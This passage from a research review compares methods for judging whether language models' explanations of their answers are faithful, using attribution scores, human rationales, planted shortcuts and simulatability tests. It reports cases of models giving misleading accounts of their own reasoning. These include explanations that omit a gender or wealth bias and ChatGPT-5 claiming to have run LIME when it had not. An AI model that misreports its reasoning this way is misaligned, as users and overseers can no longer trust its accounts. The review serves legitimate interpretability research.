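| Llama-3-8B | 69.7% | 31.7% | 70.6% | 43.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0% | 55.7% | 74.6% | 36.4% |

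Collapse depends on the task as well as the model. Mistral did not use the e-SNLI sentences, but it changed nearly all its answers when the biographies were fully masked. A flip rate means little unless the researcher also runs each example with the whole text masked to detect collapse.

Fayyaz and colleagues suspected that the collapsed models were responding to the instructions. In one e-SNLI example, input×gradient showed Llama-2 relying heavily on the word "entailment" in the instruction and largely ignoring the sentences. When the researchers allowed instruction words to be masked too, masking the words with the highest gradient scores flipped 86% to 100% of e-SNLI answers in the three open models. These flips don't prove that the instruction alone determined the original answers, because a model may also change its answer when it can no longer read the question or the permitted labels.

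Fine-tuning made the test usable. After fine-tuning, masking all the words flipped between 63% and 77% of e-SNLI answers in the original version. A model that gives every blank input the same label would flip about two-thirds, since a third of the pairs would have had that label anyway. Saliency's flip rate of 50% is therefore better than it looks. The flip rate from masking everything isn't a strict maximum, however. For Llama-2, masking the 20% of words with the most attention flipped 69.7% of labels, while masking all of them flipped 63.0%.

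Fayyaz and colleagues recommend against relying only on models that haven't been fine-tuned for the task. But a fine-tuned model is no longer the one people use, and training it to produce labels may change how it explains them. Researchers could instead choose tasks that the unmodified model can already do.

### Why the two versions disagree

The original version concluded that prompted rationales match human rationales better than attributions do, and the revision concluded the reverse. The next table compares the two versions for Mistral on e-SNLI. The original F1 scores were measured before fine-tuning, and the other three columns after it. Ranges span the results for a long and a short prompt.

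| Source of the words | F1, original | F1, revised | Flip rate, original | Flip rate, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 45.9–47.0 | 35.3 | 37.0–40.3% | 16.3% |
| Attention | 36.0 | 42.1 | 48.0% | 43.7% |
| Saliency | 46.1 | 49.7 | 52.7% | 50.0% |
| Annotators | | | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| Random | 27 | 26.5 | 32.7% | 27.0% |

Saliency already matched prompting in the original version. The flip rate for prompted words then fell by more than 20 points, while no other flip rate changed by more than 6. For this model and task, the reversal is mainly due to worse prompted lists rather than better attributions.

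The decline may come from longer fine-tuning, since the revision trained the models for ten passes through the data instead of five. A model trained longer to output only a label may become worse at listing words. Fine-tuning by itself doesn't seem to explain the decline, because in the original version it barely changed the F1 of Llama-2's prompted words on e-SNLI, from 50.9 to 50.6.

The original version has a mild form of this problem. When asked for ten words from an e-SNLI pair, the fine-tuned Mistral model gave only 8.2 usable ones on average, because some lists were too short or included words that weren't in the text. If many lists in the revision were much shorter than requested, that would explain how prompted words could match human rationales better than random words do and still flip fewer labels. This is an inference from the pattern of scores, and confirming it would require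 running both versions' prompts on the same fine-tuned models and counting the usable words.

The original comparison with human rationales also favored prompting. Annotators had marked evidence for the true label. The prompts gave the model that label and asked for words supporting it, whereas the attribution methods explained the label the model had predicted. Because the model's accuracy on e-SNLI was near 33%, the attributions there explained a wrong label about two-thirds of the time.

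Fine-tuning helped the attribution methods, as expected. For Llama-2, saliency's F1 rose from 37.3 to 45.6 and input×gradient's from 36.7 to 46.0. This reduced prompting's lead from about 14 points to 5, so correcting the labels can explain only part of the reversal.

The original version also tested fewer tasks. Prompting led attribution by the most on the biographies, where Llama-3's prompted words scored about 58 to 59 and its attributions scored between 24 and 39. The revision added FEVER, on which Llama-3's prompted words did worse than random words.

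### A study with the opposite result

Brandl and Eberle also compared self-explanations with human rationales, attribution scores and removal tests, but their results favor self-explanations. Their study first appeared as *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, and a later version adds a claim-verification task.

Brandl and Eberle used four models without further training: Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. The tasks were classifying short movie reviews in English, Danish and Italian, and detecting signs of forced labor in news articles. When a model answered correctly, Brandl and Eberle asked it which words supported the answer. They used layer-wise relevance propagation for attribution.

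On English reviews, self-explanations agreed with the human annotators' rationales at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.60 for three of the models and 0.32 to 0.35 for Mixtral. Relevance propagation had a kappa near zero in most comparisons. Yet masking the words selected by either method lowered the probability of the correct answer about as much as masking the words the annotators selected.

Mixtral's kappa is low partly because it listed fewer words than the annotators marked. In one set of English reviews, it listed 14% of the words, while annotators marked 29%. Even if annotators had marked every word it listed, kappa would have been only about 0.57.

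Agreement was weaker on the news articles. Kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.16 for signs that employers were exploiting workers' vulnerability, and from 0.24 to 0.44 for physical and sexual violence, which articles tend to describe with more distinctive words. Movie reviews are usually written to express an opinion, so people and models can both easily find suitable words in them.

### What could explain the conflict

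The two studies differ in almost every design choice that could affect the result.

| Design choice | Fayyaz and colleagues | Brandl and Eberle |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution method | Attention, saliency, input×gradient | Relevance propagation |
| Words competing for the top ranks | Words in the text being classified | Words in the whole prompt |
| Answers included | All | Correct ones only |
| Label explained | In the original version, the true label in prompts for the human comparison and the predicted label elsewhere | The true label, which the model had also predicted |
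| Fine-tuning | Yes, for the main results | No |
| Number of words | Same as annotators, with extra words cut | Upper limit for reviews, not always obeyed; no limit for articles |
| Removal score | Share of labels changed | Change in probability |

Fayyaz and colleagues found that fine-tuning brought attributions closer to human rationales but did little to bring the words models chose when prompted closer to them. Fine-tuning therefore probably contributes to the conflict with Brandl and Eberle's results. In their original results for models without fine-tuning, Fayyaz and colleagues, like Brandl and Eberle, found that self-explanations were generally closer than attributions to human rationales. But even without fine-tuning, their gradient scores matched human rationales clearly better than random words did, whereas relevance propagation in Brandl and Eberle's study was close to chance.

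Instruction words are a likely explanation for that remaining difference. Brandl and Eberle used relevance propagation to select as many words as the annotators had marked, and they report that the most relevant tokens were typically part of the instruction, such as the question or the definition of a class. Suppose the prompt for the toy review is "Is the sentiment positive or negative?" and the two highest-scoring words are "sentiment" and "positive". The rationale then contains no words from the review. It agrees with the annotators about the six words they left unmarked, but that much agreement is expected by chance, so kappa is zero.

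The attribution scores could still be right, since a model needs its instructions to answer. They explained why the model answered "positive" to the whole prompt, while annotators explained why the review was positive. Brandl and Eberle suggest contrastive attribution to get more task-specific scores. It explains why the model chose one label over another, so instruction words that support both labels equally should cancel out. A simpler check would be to rank only the words in the review, as Fayyaz and colleagues did. If kappa then rose well above zero, competition from instruction words would be the main cause of the low agreement. Otherwise, relevance propagation itself would be the more likely cause.

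Fayyaz and colleagues also found that the number of words masked matters. For fine-tuned Mistral, masking the words it listed when prompted flipped 37% to 40% of e-SNLI labels when the researchers cut each list to the annotators' length. Masking the full lists flipped about 51%, roughly the same as with saliency.

One e-SNLI pair suggests that shortening a model's word list can remove important words. The first sentence describes Asian individuals taking pictures of something unidentified, and the second says that Asians play soccer in the park. Annotators marked "taking", "pictures", "play" and "soccer". Mistral listed "Asian", "individuals", "taking", "pictures", "unidentified", "thing", "soccer" and "park", in the order they appear. The first four words all come from the first sentence, so keeping only those removes "soccer", which is needed for the contradiction. If models often list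 words in reading order, the first few aren't necessarily the most important.

In Brandl and Eberle's removal test on news articles, Llama-3.1 named 23% of the words for exploitation of vulnerability, while annotators marked 5%. The test therefore removed more than four times as much text for the self-explanations as for the human rationales or the attributions, so equal scores don't show that the self-explanations were equally faithful.

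The results are harder to reconcile on the movie reviews, where the lists were closer in length. The words that relevance propagation chose overlapped with the words people chose about as much as expected by chance, yet masking either set had a similar effect. The models may have relied on two largely separate sets of words, or the test may not have been sensitive enough to tell good lists from bad ones.

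Including only correct answers is unlikely to explain the conflict on reviews, because the models classified at least 85% of the English reviews correctly, and usually about 98%. On e-SNLI without fine-tuning, including only correct answers would have excluded about two-thirds of the examples. It would also have made the true and predicted labels identical, removing the disadvantage that attribution methods had in the original version of the Fayyaz study.

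The near-zero match for relevance propagation is probably due more to which words were eligible than to attribution in general. The very low flip rate for prompted words in the revised Fayyaz study may likewise reflect what long fine-tuning did to the lists. Neither result is a good basis for a general ranking of self-explanations and attributions.

### Explanations of classroom scores

In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP with language models' choices on much longer texts. Experts had rated 15-minute segments of mathematics lessons from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. The researchers fine-tuned eight BERT-type models to predict these ratings and used SHAP to score each sentence's contribution. They also prompted nine language models to rate the segments and list the ten sentences that had most influenced a score.

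On average, SHAP's top ten sentences and a language model's top ten shared only one or two. Two random sets of ten from a segment of 100 sentences would share one on average. The average rank correlation was also low, at 0.06.

This doesn't show that the language models misreported their reasons, because the SHAP values came from the fine-tuned models. Two models can base their ratings of the same lesson on different sentences, and the explanations of both can be accurate. The prompt also described the score as an expert's, although it was a model's prediction, so the language models were explaining a rating attributed to someone else.

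Bueno and colleagues next removed the chosen sentences one at a time and had each model rate the segment again. After ten removals, the net fall in the rating averaged 0.18 points for the fine-tuned models, whose sentences SHAP chose, and 0.17 points for the language models, which chose their own. The researchers conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful, although these averages are almost the same.

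SHAP does better relative to the spread of the ratings, because the fine-tuned models scored most segments close to 4. BERT-large's rating fell by 0.33, and its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.41. The largest Qwen model's rating fell by 0.39, but its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.13. For both models, the selected sentences had a much larger effect than random sentences of similar length.

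The averages may also understate the influence of the sentences that language models chose. Removing a moment of poor feedback should raise the rating, and removing good feedback should lower it. The researchers kept the signs of these changes when averaging them, so the effects partly cancel. Correctly chosen sentences could therefore pull the average down when they explain a low rating.

The best evidence for SHAP is that removing its top sentence often caused a large immediate change in the language models' ratings, whereas removing a language model's own first choice changed its rating by about 0.04 points or less on average. Both kinds of explanation are tested on the same model here, unlike in the comparison of the two top-ten lists.

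But the fine-tuned models had learned little about feedback quality. Their average error was between 0.96 and 1.00 points, and always predicting the median rating would have given an error of 0.96. SHAP may have accurately identified what influenced these models without identifying what made the feedback good or bad. The dataset has no human rationales that could help distinguish the two.

### Explanations of matched records

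*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) avoided two of these problems by applying feature attribution to the language models' own answers and by using a task the models could mostly do. In entity resolution, a model decides whether two database records describe the same thing. For example, one record might list a Nikon D850 camera and the other a Nikon D750. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B on ten datasets.

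Teofili and colleagues compared models' explanations of their own answers with those from three other methods. Each model gave an answer, scored the importance of each field (such as a camera's model name) or each word, and wrote a counterfactual, which here is an edited pair of records. Of the three methods, LEMON builds on LIME, CERTA copies values from a third record until the answer changes, and MINUN searches for short edits that reverse the answer.

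To test the importance scores, they removed between 10% and 90% of the highest-scoring features, measured how well the model still matched records, and computed the area under the performance curve. Performance falls quickly if the ranking is good, so a smaller area is better. For counterfactuals, they measured how often the edit reversed the answer.

| Test | Self-explanations | Methods that repeatedly alter the input |
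|---|---|---|
| Area after removing important fields (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Area after removing important words (lower is better) | 0.13–0.31 | Below 0.1 |
| Counterfactuals that reverse the answer, editing fields | 63–81% | 82–100% |

These results show that self-explanations can do worse than attributions even without fine-tuning or label collapse. However, the circularity objection is strong here because LEMON itself masks or replaces features. CERTA's counterfactuals always succeeded because it keeps changing a record until the answer reverses, whereas a model that writes one counterfactual with its answer cannot test it first. The study also gives no result for a random ranking, so it is unclear how much information the self-explanations contain.

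The self-explanations were also unstable. When the researchers changed the prompt style, field rankings from the different prompts often had a Kendall's tau between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Rankings of whole fields were often almost unrelated to rankings built from the same model's word scores. CERTA's field and word rankings also agreed poorly, with average taus of 0.15 for ChatGPT-5, 0.21 for Llama and 0.35 for Claude, so a researcher using CERTA as the reference would get different rankings depending on whether they used fields or words.

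The study also compared explanations of right and wrong answers, which is relevant to Brandl and Eberle's decision to include only right answers. For Claude, the area was about 0.47 lower for right answers than for wrong ones when the prompt contained no worked examples, and 0.09 lower when it contained some. For the other two models, the difference was at most 0.05. Teofili and colleagues interpret a lower area as greater faithfulness, but this may not be valid for wrong answers. If they measured performance against the true labels, removing the evidence behind a wrong answer could make the answer right, which would increase the area and make a faithful explanation look unfaithful.

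The researchers also asked the models how they had calculated their importance scores and collected 20 responses from each. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave its formulas, although some responses called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb similar to LIME and said it hadn't run the full method. Llama's accounts varied from one record to the next. None of the models had run an attribution algorithm, so ChatGPT-5's claim to have run LIME was itself an unfaithful explanation.

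Teofili and colleagues still found a use for self-explanations. Their method, Ellmer, collects the features a model names most often under three prompts, then runs LEMON, CERTA or MINUN on only those features. The results were nearly as good as those of the full methods, and the language model processed only a tenth to a hundredth as many tokens. This suggests that self-explanations can identify promising features even when their scores are unreliable. But Ellmer initially keeps half of the fields, and the researchers don't report how well it works with a random half.

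## Checks where the real reason is known or behaviour can be predicted

On easy inputs, one rationale can satisfy every reference. In the toy review, "superb" gets the most attention and the highest score under every attribution method, the annotators marked it, and removing it lowers the model's score by 30 points. A model that names "superb" passes all of these checks, but so would a model that had no access to its own computation and named the word people usually name in such reviews. Inputs are informative when the model relies on something people would not mark, because an accurate explanation then has to differ from a conventional one. Experimenters rarely find such inputs by chance, so they usually create them.

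### Shortcuts planted during training

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained classifiers to rely on meaningless tokens and then checked whether attribution methods could find them. They used short movie reviews, long movie reviews and Wikipedia comments that people had labeled as toxic or not. They inserted new tokens into copies of some texts and gave each copy the label that the tokens dictated, which made each dataset 20% larger. There were three kinds of shortcut:

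- *Single token*: #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- *Token in context*: #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- *Ordered pair*: #0 followed by #1 means label 0, and the reverse order means label 1.

Two checks confirmed that the models used the shortcuts. Models trained on the altered data had at least 99.7% accuracy on new texts containing a shortcut. Models trained on the original data had 50% accuracy on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label.

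Bastings and colleagues measured precision among the k top-ranked tokens, where k is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others. The table gives the range of precision across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

| Attribution method | BERT | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, average of the vector's entries | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
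| Input×gradient | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

Scoring tokens by the length of the gradient vector found nearly every shortcut in BERT, but averaging the vector's entries found fewer than half, probably because positive and negative entries cancel. Results also depended on the model and the shortcut. In the recurrent network, input×gradient found every single-token shortcut, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut on long reviews. A method that passes the simplest version of this test may therefore fail on a slightly harder one.

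Removal tests ranked the methods differently. In Zhou and Shah's experiments with RoBERTa, gradient saliency did worst of all the real methods and LIME did much better. One possible reason is that saliency scores have no sign, so words that count against the answer can rank alongside words that support it. This lowers a comprehensiveness score but matters less when the task is to find a dominant planted token.

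This test has a clearer right answer than any comparison with attention or annotators. But the planted tokens are artificial and perfectly reliable, so a method that finds them could still miss a weaker cue in ordinary text. The test also covered only attribution methods, on classifiers that don't write explanations.

### Answers that must have come from a passage

When a passage contradicts a fact that a model has learned, the model's answer can show whether it came from the passage or from memory, without retraining. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) gave five models such passages. One question asked where the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters. The model answers "Newport" from memory, but the answer in the passage was Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have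 used the passage, so a good explanation should highlight the passage and especially the word "Ankara". Other prompts contained two passages with different answers, such as Ankara and Calgary.

The comparison covered leave-one-out, integrated gradients, the attention weights of one influential head in the last layer, and a new method called MechLight. MechLight selects the head that does most to raise the model's answer above the competing answer, and uses its attention weights as word scores.

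The table shows results for a single contradictory passage. The first column of figures shows how much the five highest word scores reduced uncertainty about whether the model had used the passage or its memory. The second is based on the rank of the answer word, scored as 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. All figures are medians across models and datasets, except for the attention score, which is a mean.

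| Method | Uncertainty removed | Score for ranking the answer word |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 19.8% | 0.175 |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 0.345 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | 0.310 |
| Attention, one head | about 9% | 0.147 |

Integrated gradients often ranked "Ankara" near the top when the model had used it, but its scores barely showed whether the model had used the passage at all. All four methods did worse on long passages. With two long passages, leave-one-out and integrated gradients tended to favor the later one, while the two attention-based methods favored the earlier one. This pattern held when Sun and colleagues swapped the passages.

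Knowing which passage the model used doesn't fully determine which words an explanation should highlight. Sun and colleagues examined 50 cases per dataset in which the answer word was missing from the top five highlights. Some highlights fell on punctuation or words like "The", but others fell on names near the answer or question words such as "In what country". A model has to use the question to produce the right kind of answer, so some of these apparent failures may be accurate explanations. MechLight also has an advantage because it must be given the competing answer, which ordinary users rarely know.

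Sun and colleagues make mixed comments about whether scores on removal tests are linked to usefulness. They call the poor results for integrated gradients and attention surprising because both do well on removal tests. Elsewhere, they say that the better results for leave-one-out and MechLight confirm a possible link between removal scores and usefulness.

### Hints planted in prompts

An experimenter can test a model's self-explanation by putting a cue in the prompt. In the biasing-features test, the cue is a hint, and an explanation fails if the hint changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) credit Turpin and colleagues (2023) with one of the first studies of this kind. Turpin and colleagues found that explanations could hide a model's social bias and its tendency to agree with users. Chen and colleagues (2025) used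 hidden cues to test reasoning models.

The result depends on how a study scores answers that the hint didn't change. Parcalabescu and Frank counted them as passes, so GPT-2, whose answers almost never changed, got a perfect score. Counting only changed answers avoids this, but leaves fewer cases to score as models become less sensitive to hints.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this a "vanishing signal problem" and argues that hint tests no longer suit the most capable models. It quotes a 2025 report in which Anthropic said it had no viable dedicated evaluation for the faithfulness of its model's reasoning. The argument is convincing for crude hints, which a good model should ignore, but weaker for cues that occur naturally in a question, such as a person's gender or income, because these can affect a capable model's answers too.

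### Changing one concept at a time

Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Most of its explanations cited skills, personality or age, and none mentioned gender.

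To measure such omissions, they compare two quantities for each *concept* in a question, such as the candidates' genders or ages:

- The *causal effect* is how much the model's distribution of answers shifts when the concept changes, averaged over the alternative values. They measure the shift with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.
- The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as an influence, counting explanations for both the original and the edited questions.

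Faithfulness is the Pearson correlation, across a question's concepts, between each concept's effect and how often the explanations mention it. It is 1 if the frequency of mentions rises exactly linearly with the effect, and negative if the explanations tend to mention less influential concepts more often.

GPT-4o identified the concepts, rewrote the questions to remove or replace each one, and judged which concepts the explanations cited. Each tested model answered every version 50 times. Most questions contain only a few concepts, so Matton and colleagues pooled information across the dataset with a statistical model, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size. The table shows average faithfulness on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 90% credible intervals.

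| Model | Social bias | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, has the highest scores, but the intervals overlap too much to establish a ranking. The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, then asks who is generally incompetent.

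| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect, mentions | GPT-4o: effect, mentions | Claude: effect, mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37, 1.00 | 0.03, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.55 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 0.02 | 0.64, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.10 |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o almost always answered that the question couldn't be settled, and gave the ambiguity of the men's actions as its reason. But when the question no longer mentioned wealth, the model often chose the man asking for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model avoid such judgments when a question mentions social identity, a reason the model's explanations never mentioned.

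The overall scores can be misleading. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question because its explanations always mentioned the most influential concept, even though they almost never mentioned wealth, which also had a substantial effect. For Claude, no concept had a noticeable effect, so there were hardly any effects for mentions to correlate with. Its score of 0.45 probably comes mostly from the assumption that faithfulness is similar across the dataset.

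In a medical question about a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect (0.32). They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

Unlike a planted shortcut, the reference here is an estimate, obtained from a removal test applied to concepts instead of words. A language model rewrites the question, which avoids broken sentences, but Matton and colleagues found some errors in the rewritten questions. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated.

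### Grading the measures themselves

Explanations with known faithfulness can also be used to test the measures. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define the *diagnosticity* of a measure F as

D(F) = P(F scores u above v | u is more faithful than v),

where u and v are two explanations of the same prediction. The difficulty is finding pairs for which the better explanation is known. Chan and colleagues took u from LIME, leave-one-out or a gradient method, and gave v random word scores. For each combination of model and dataset, they used 8,000 pairs. The table shows averages over three datasets for BERT and for a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of neighboring words.

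| Measure | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Correlation between importance and probability as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation between importance and probability as words are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words removed before the label flips | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word flips the label | 8.1% | 10.5% |

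The figures in the last row are so low because removing one word rarely flips a label, and ties again count as failures. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which need about five model runs per explanation, while the two correlation measures need an average of 87.

The diagnosticity estimate relies on the unverified assumption that the attribution methods are more faithful than random scores. If the probability that the random scores are the more faithful in each pair is below ε, the estimate is provably off by less than ε, but nobody can measure ε. LIME and leave-one-out also have their usual advantage on removal tests. High diagnosticity therefore shows that a measure can distinguish attribution methods from random scores, but not that it can rank two attribution methods.

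Some measures do worse than chance on this test. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) applied it to soft masking. Soft comprehensiveness scored 0.529, compared with 0.394 for the ordinary version it was meant to improve on, and soft sufficiency scored 0.462, compared with 0.349. Soft masking improved both measures, but only soft comprehensiveness scored above the 0.5 expected from a coin flip. Soft sufficiency's low score fits Huang and Chan's later finding that it rewarded methods for giving every word a high score.

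Zaman and Srivastava had better grounds for calling one explanation more faithful than another because they had edited the knowledge stored in their models. But their ratings of the faithfulness measures still depended on how they edited the models.

When they changed the weights of the Qwen model instead of stating the new facts in the prompt, the fact-checking results looked quite different.

| Test | New facts in the prompt | New facts in the weights |
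|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.459 |
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.484 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.478 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.554 | 0.541 |

Zaman and Srivastava report a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of fact-checking scores and conclude that the editing method doesn't significantly alter the results. But that correlation depends on two pass-or-fail tests that scored near zero under both editing methods. Among the other six scores, the correlation is about −0.4. The weight edits may have worked less well than the prompts, but either way, a high score under one kind of edit doesn't establish that a test is reliable.

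### Predicting the model's answers

*Simulatability* is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to other inputs. It doesn't require a known reason. If a model says that a patient's age decided its diagnosis, an observer should be able to predict what happens when the age changes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures this in two steps:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

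normalized gain = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an observer predicts 70% of answers correctly without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 points, so the normalized gain is 33%. A negative value means the explanations made the predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of inputs. Most pairs came from tables of real data about topics such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The inputs in each pair differed in at most two features. Five other language models acted as observers. They received the first input, the tested model's answer to it and the second input. They then predicted the tested model's answer to the second input, with and without the explanation.

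Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 36.5% after normalization. Larger Qwen 3 models had more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size. Averaged over models, the normalized gain was 42.8% for diabetes diagnosis but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit.

Perfect prediction isn't always possible, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. An observer who always predicted Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have a normalized gain of 77.8%. The gain from the explanations was 35.6%, a little under half of that maximum.

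Explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% for the leading proprietary ones. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved and killed the men, although the principle it had cited implied that the car should continue straight.

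That case resembles the nurse example, but it wasn't typical. In the income task, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, while changes in race, sex or age made little difference. The researchers conclude that most failures come from difficulty describing how the model uses relevant features, not from attempts to hide bias. They leave open whether the results would apply where a model has a reason to conceal its reasoning.

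### Information about the model or about the task

An explanation can help an observer without revealing anything specific to the model that wrote it. For example, it might mention a relevant medical fact that the observer had overlooked but any competent model would use. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalized gains.

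| Model explained | Its own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |

Self-explanations did better in every family, and the differences are statistically reliable. But explanations from other models provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit. The researchers attribute the remaining advantage to privileged self-knowledge. Access to a private reasoning trace could explain some of it, although the Gemma models had no such trace and still showed an advantage. The advantage could also arise because a model's explanations and answers draw on the same general beliefs, for example about what causes heart disease. Its explanations would then fit its behavior better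 than another model's would, even if the model had no access to the computation behind a particular answer.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran a similar test on different kinds of explanation. They used 1,204 pairs of questions, and the two questions in each pair were about the same Wikipedia passage. The observer, GPT-5 mini, predicted a model's answer to the second question, with or without an explanation of the model's answer to the first. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions. An attribution method that alters the input chose the important sentences and words.

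| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence plus important words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Important evidence, reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Single words were almost useless to the observer, although many comparisons between rationales and references use lists of single words. A word can be important to the model and still reveal little about how the model used it. Rewording the evidence more fluently didn't help either. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, and this result held when DeepSeek-R1 was the observer.

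Hong and Roth then gave the observer one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning had added 24.0 points when the observer predicted Llama's own answers. It added an average of 18.2 points, about three-quarters as much, when the observer predicted the other two models' answers. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the questions, as Hong and Roth conclude.

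The design makes this especially likely because the second question isn't a small change to the first, so a reason for one answer may have no bearing on the other. In one of the paper's examples, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the observer is given reasoning that the passage doesn't mention that office. The observer could work out from this alone that the model would decline to answer. The first question may have been about the same office, but if such overlaps are common, part of the gain comes from giving away the answer. The pairs in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* are better suited to testing a stated reason because the items in each pair differ in only one or two features.

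The transfer results are a strong reason not to treat the whole gain as evidence of self-knowledge, but a weaker reason to doubt that the explanations are accurate. If two models both diagnose heart disease mainly from the type of chest pain, the same explanation can be true of both and help an observer predict either one. But a model could also produce that explanation by describing how such diagnoses usually work, without using any information about its own computation. The two possibilities lead to different predictions only when the model departs from the usual reasoning, as GPT-5.2 did in the pedestrian dilemma. An average over thousands of ordinary cases can hide how well explanations perform when that happens.

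## Combining the references in one evaluation

Averaging over references can hide as much as averaging over inputs. A rationale that agrees well with human rationales but poorly with attribution scores can get the same overall score as one that does the reverse, even though the two results call for different follow-up. A few research teams have scored explanations against several references and reported each result separately, which shows what an overall score would have left out.

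### Five properties of attribution methods

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared attribution methods on e-SNLI, movie reviews and tweets labeled by sentiment. They trained a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT on each task, starting from five random seeds, and measured five properties:

- *Agreement with human rationales*: how high a method ranks the words that annotators marked.
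- *Confidence indication*: how well a simple regression can predict the model's confidence from the gap between the word scores for its chosen label and those for the other labels.
- *Faithfulness*: how fast performance falls as the experimenters mask 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the words, highest-scoring first. They report the area under the performance curve, so lower is better.
- *Rationale consistency*: whether two copies of a model with similar internal activations on an input also get similar word scores.
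- *Dataset consistency*: whether two inputs that produce similar activations in one model also get similar word scores.

They rescaled each of the five properties to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. A gradient method had the best or second-best average in all nine combinations of task and model, and LIME had the best in two. The table compares LIME with the version of input×gradient that takes the length of each word's vector, for BERT on e-SNLI.

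| Measure | LIME | Input×gradient | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people (higher is better) | 0.465 | 0.624 | 0.297 |
| Largest error in predicting confidence (lower is better) | 0.368 | 0.568 | 0.527 |
| Area under the masking curve (lower is better) | 48.1 | 37.1 | 56.1 |
| Rationale consistency (higher is better) | 0.519 | 0.311 | −0.004 |
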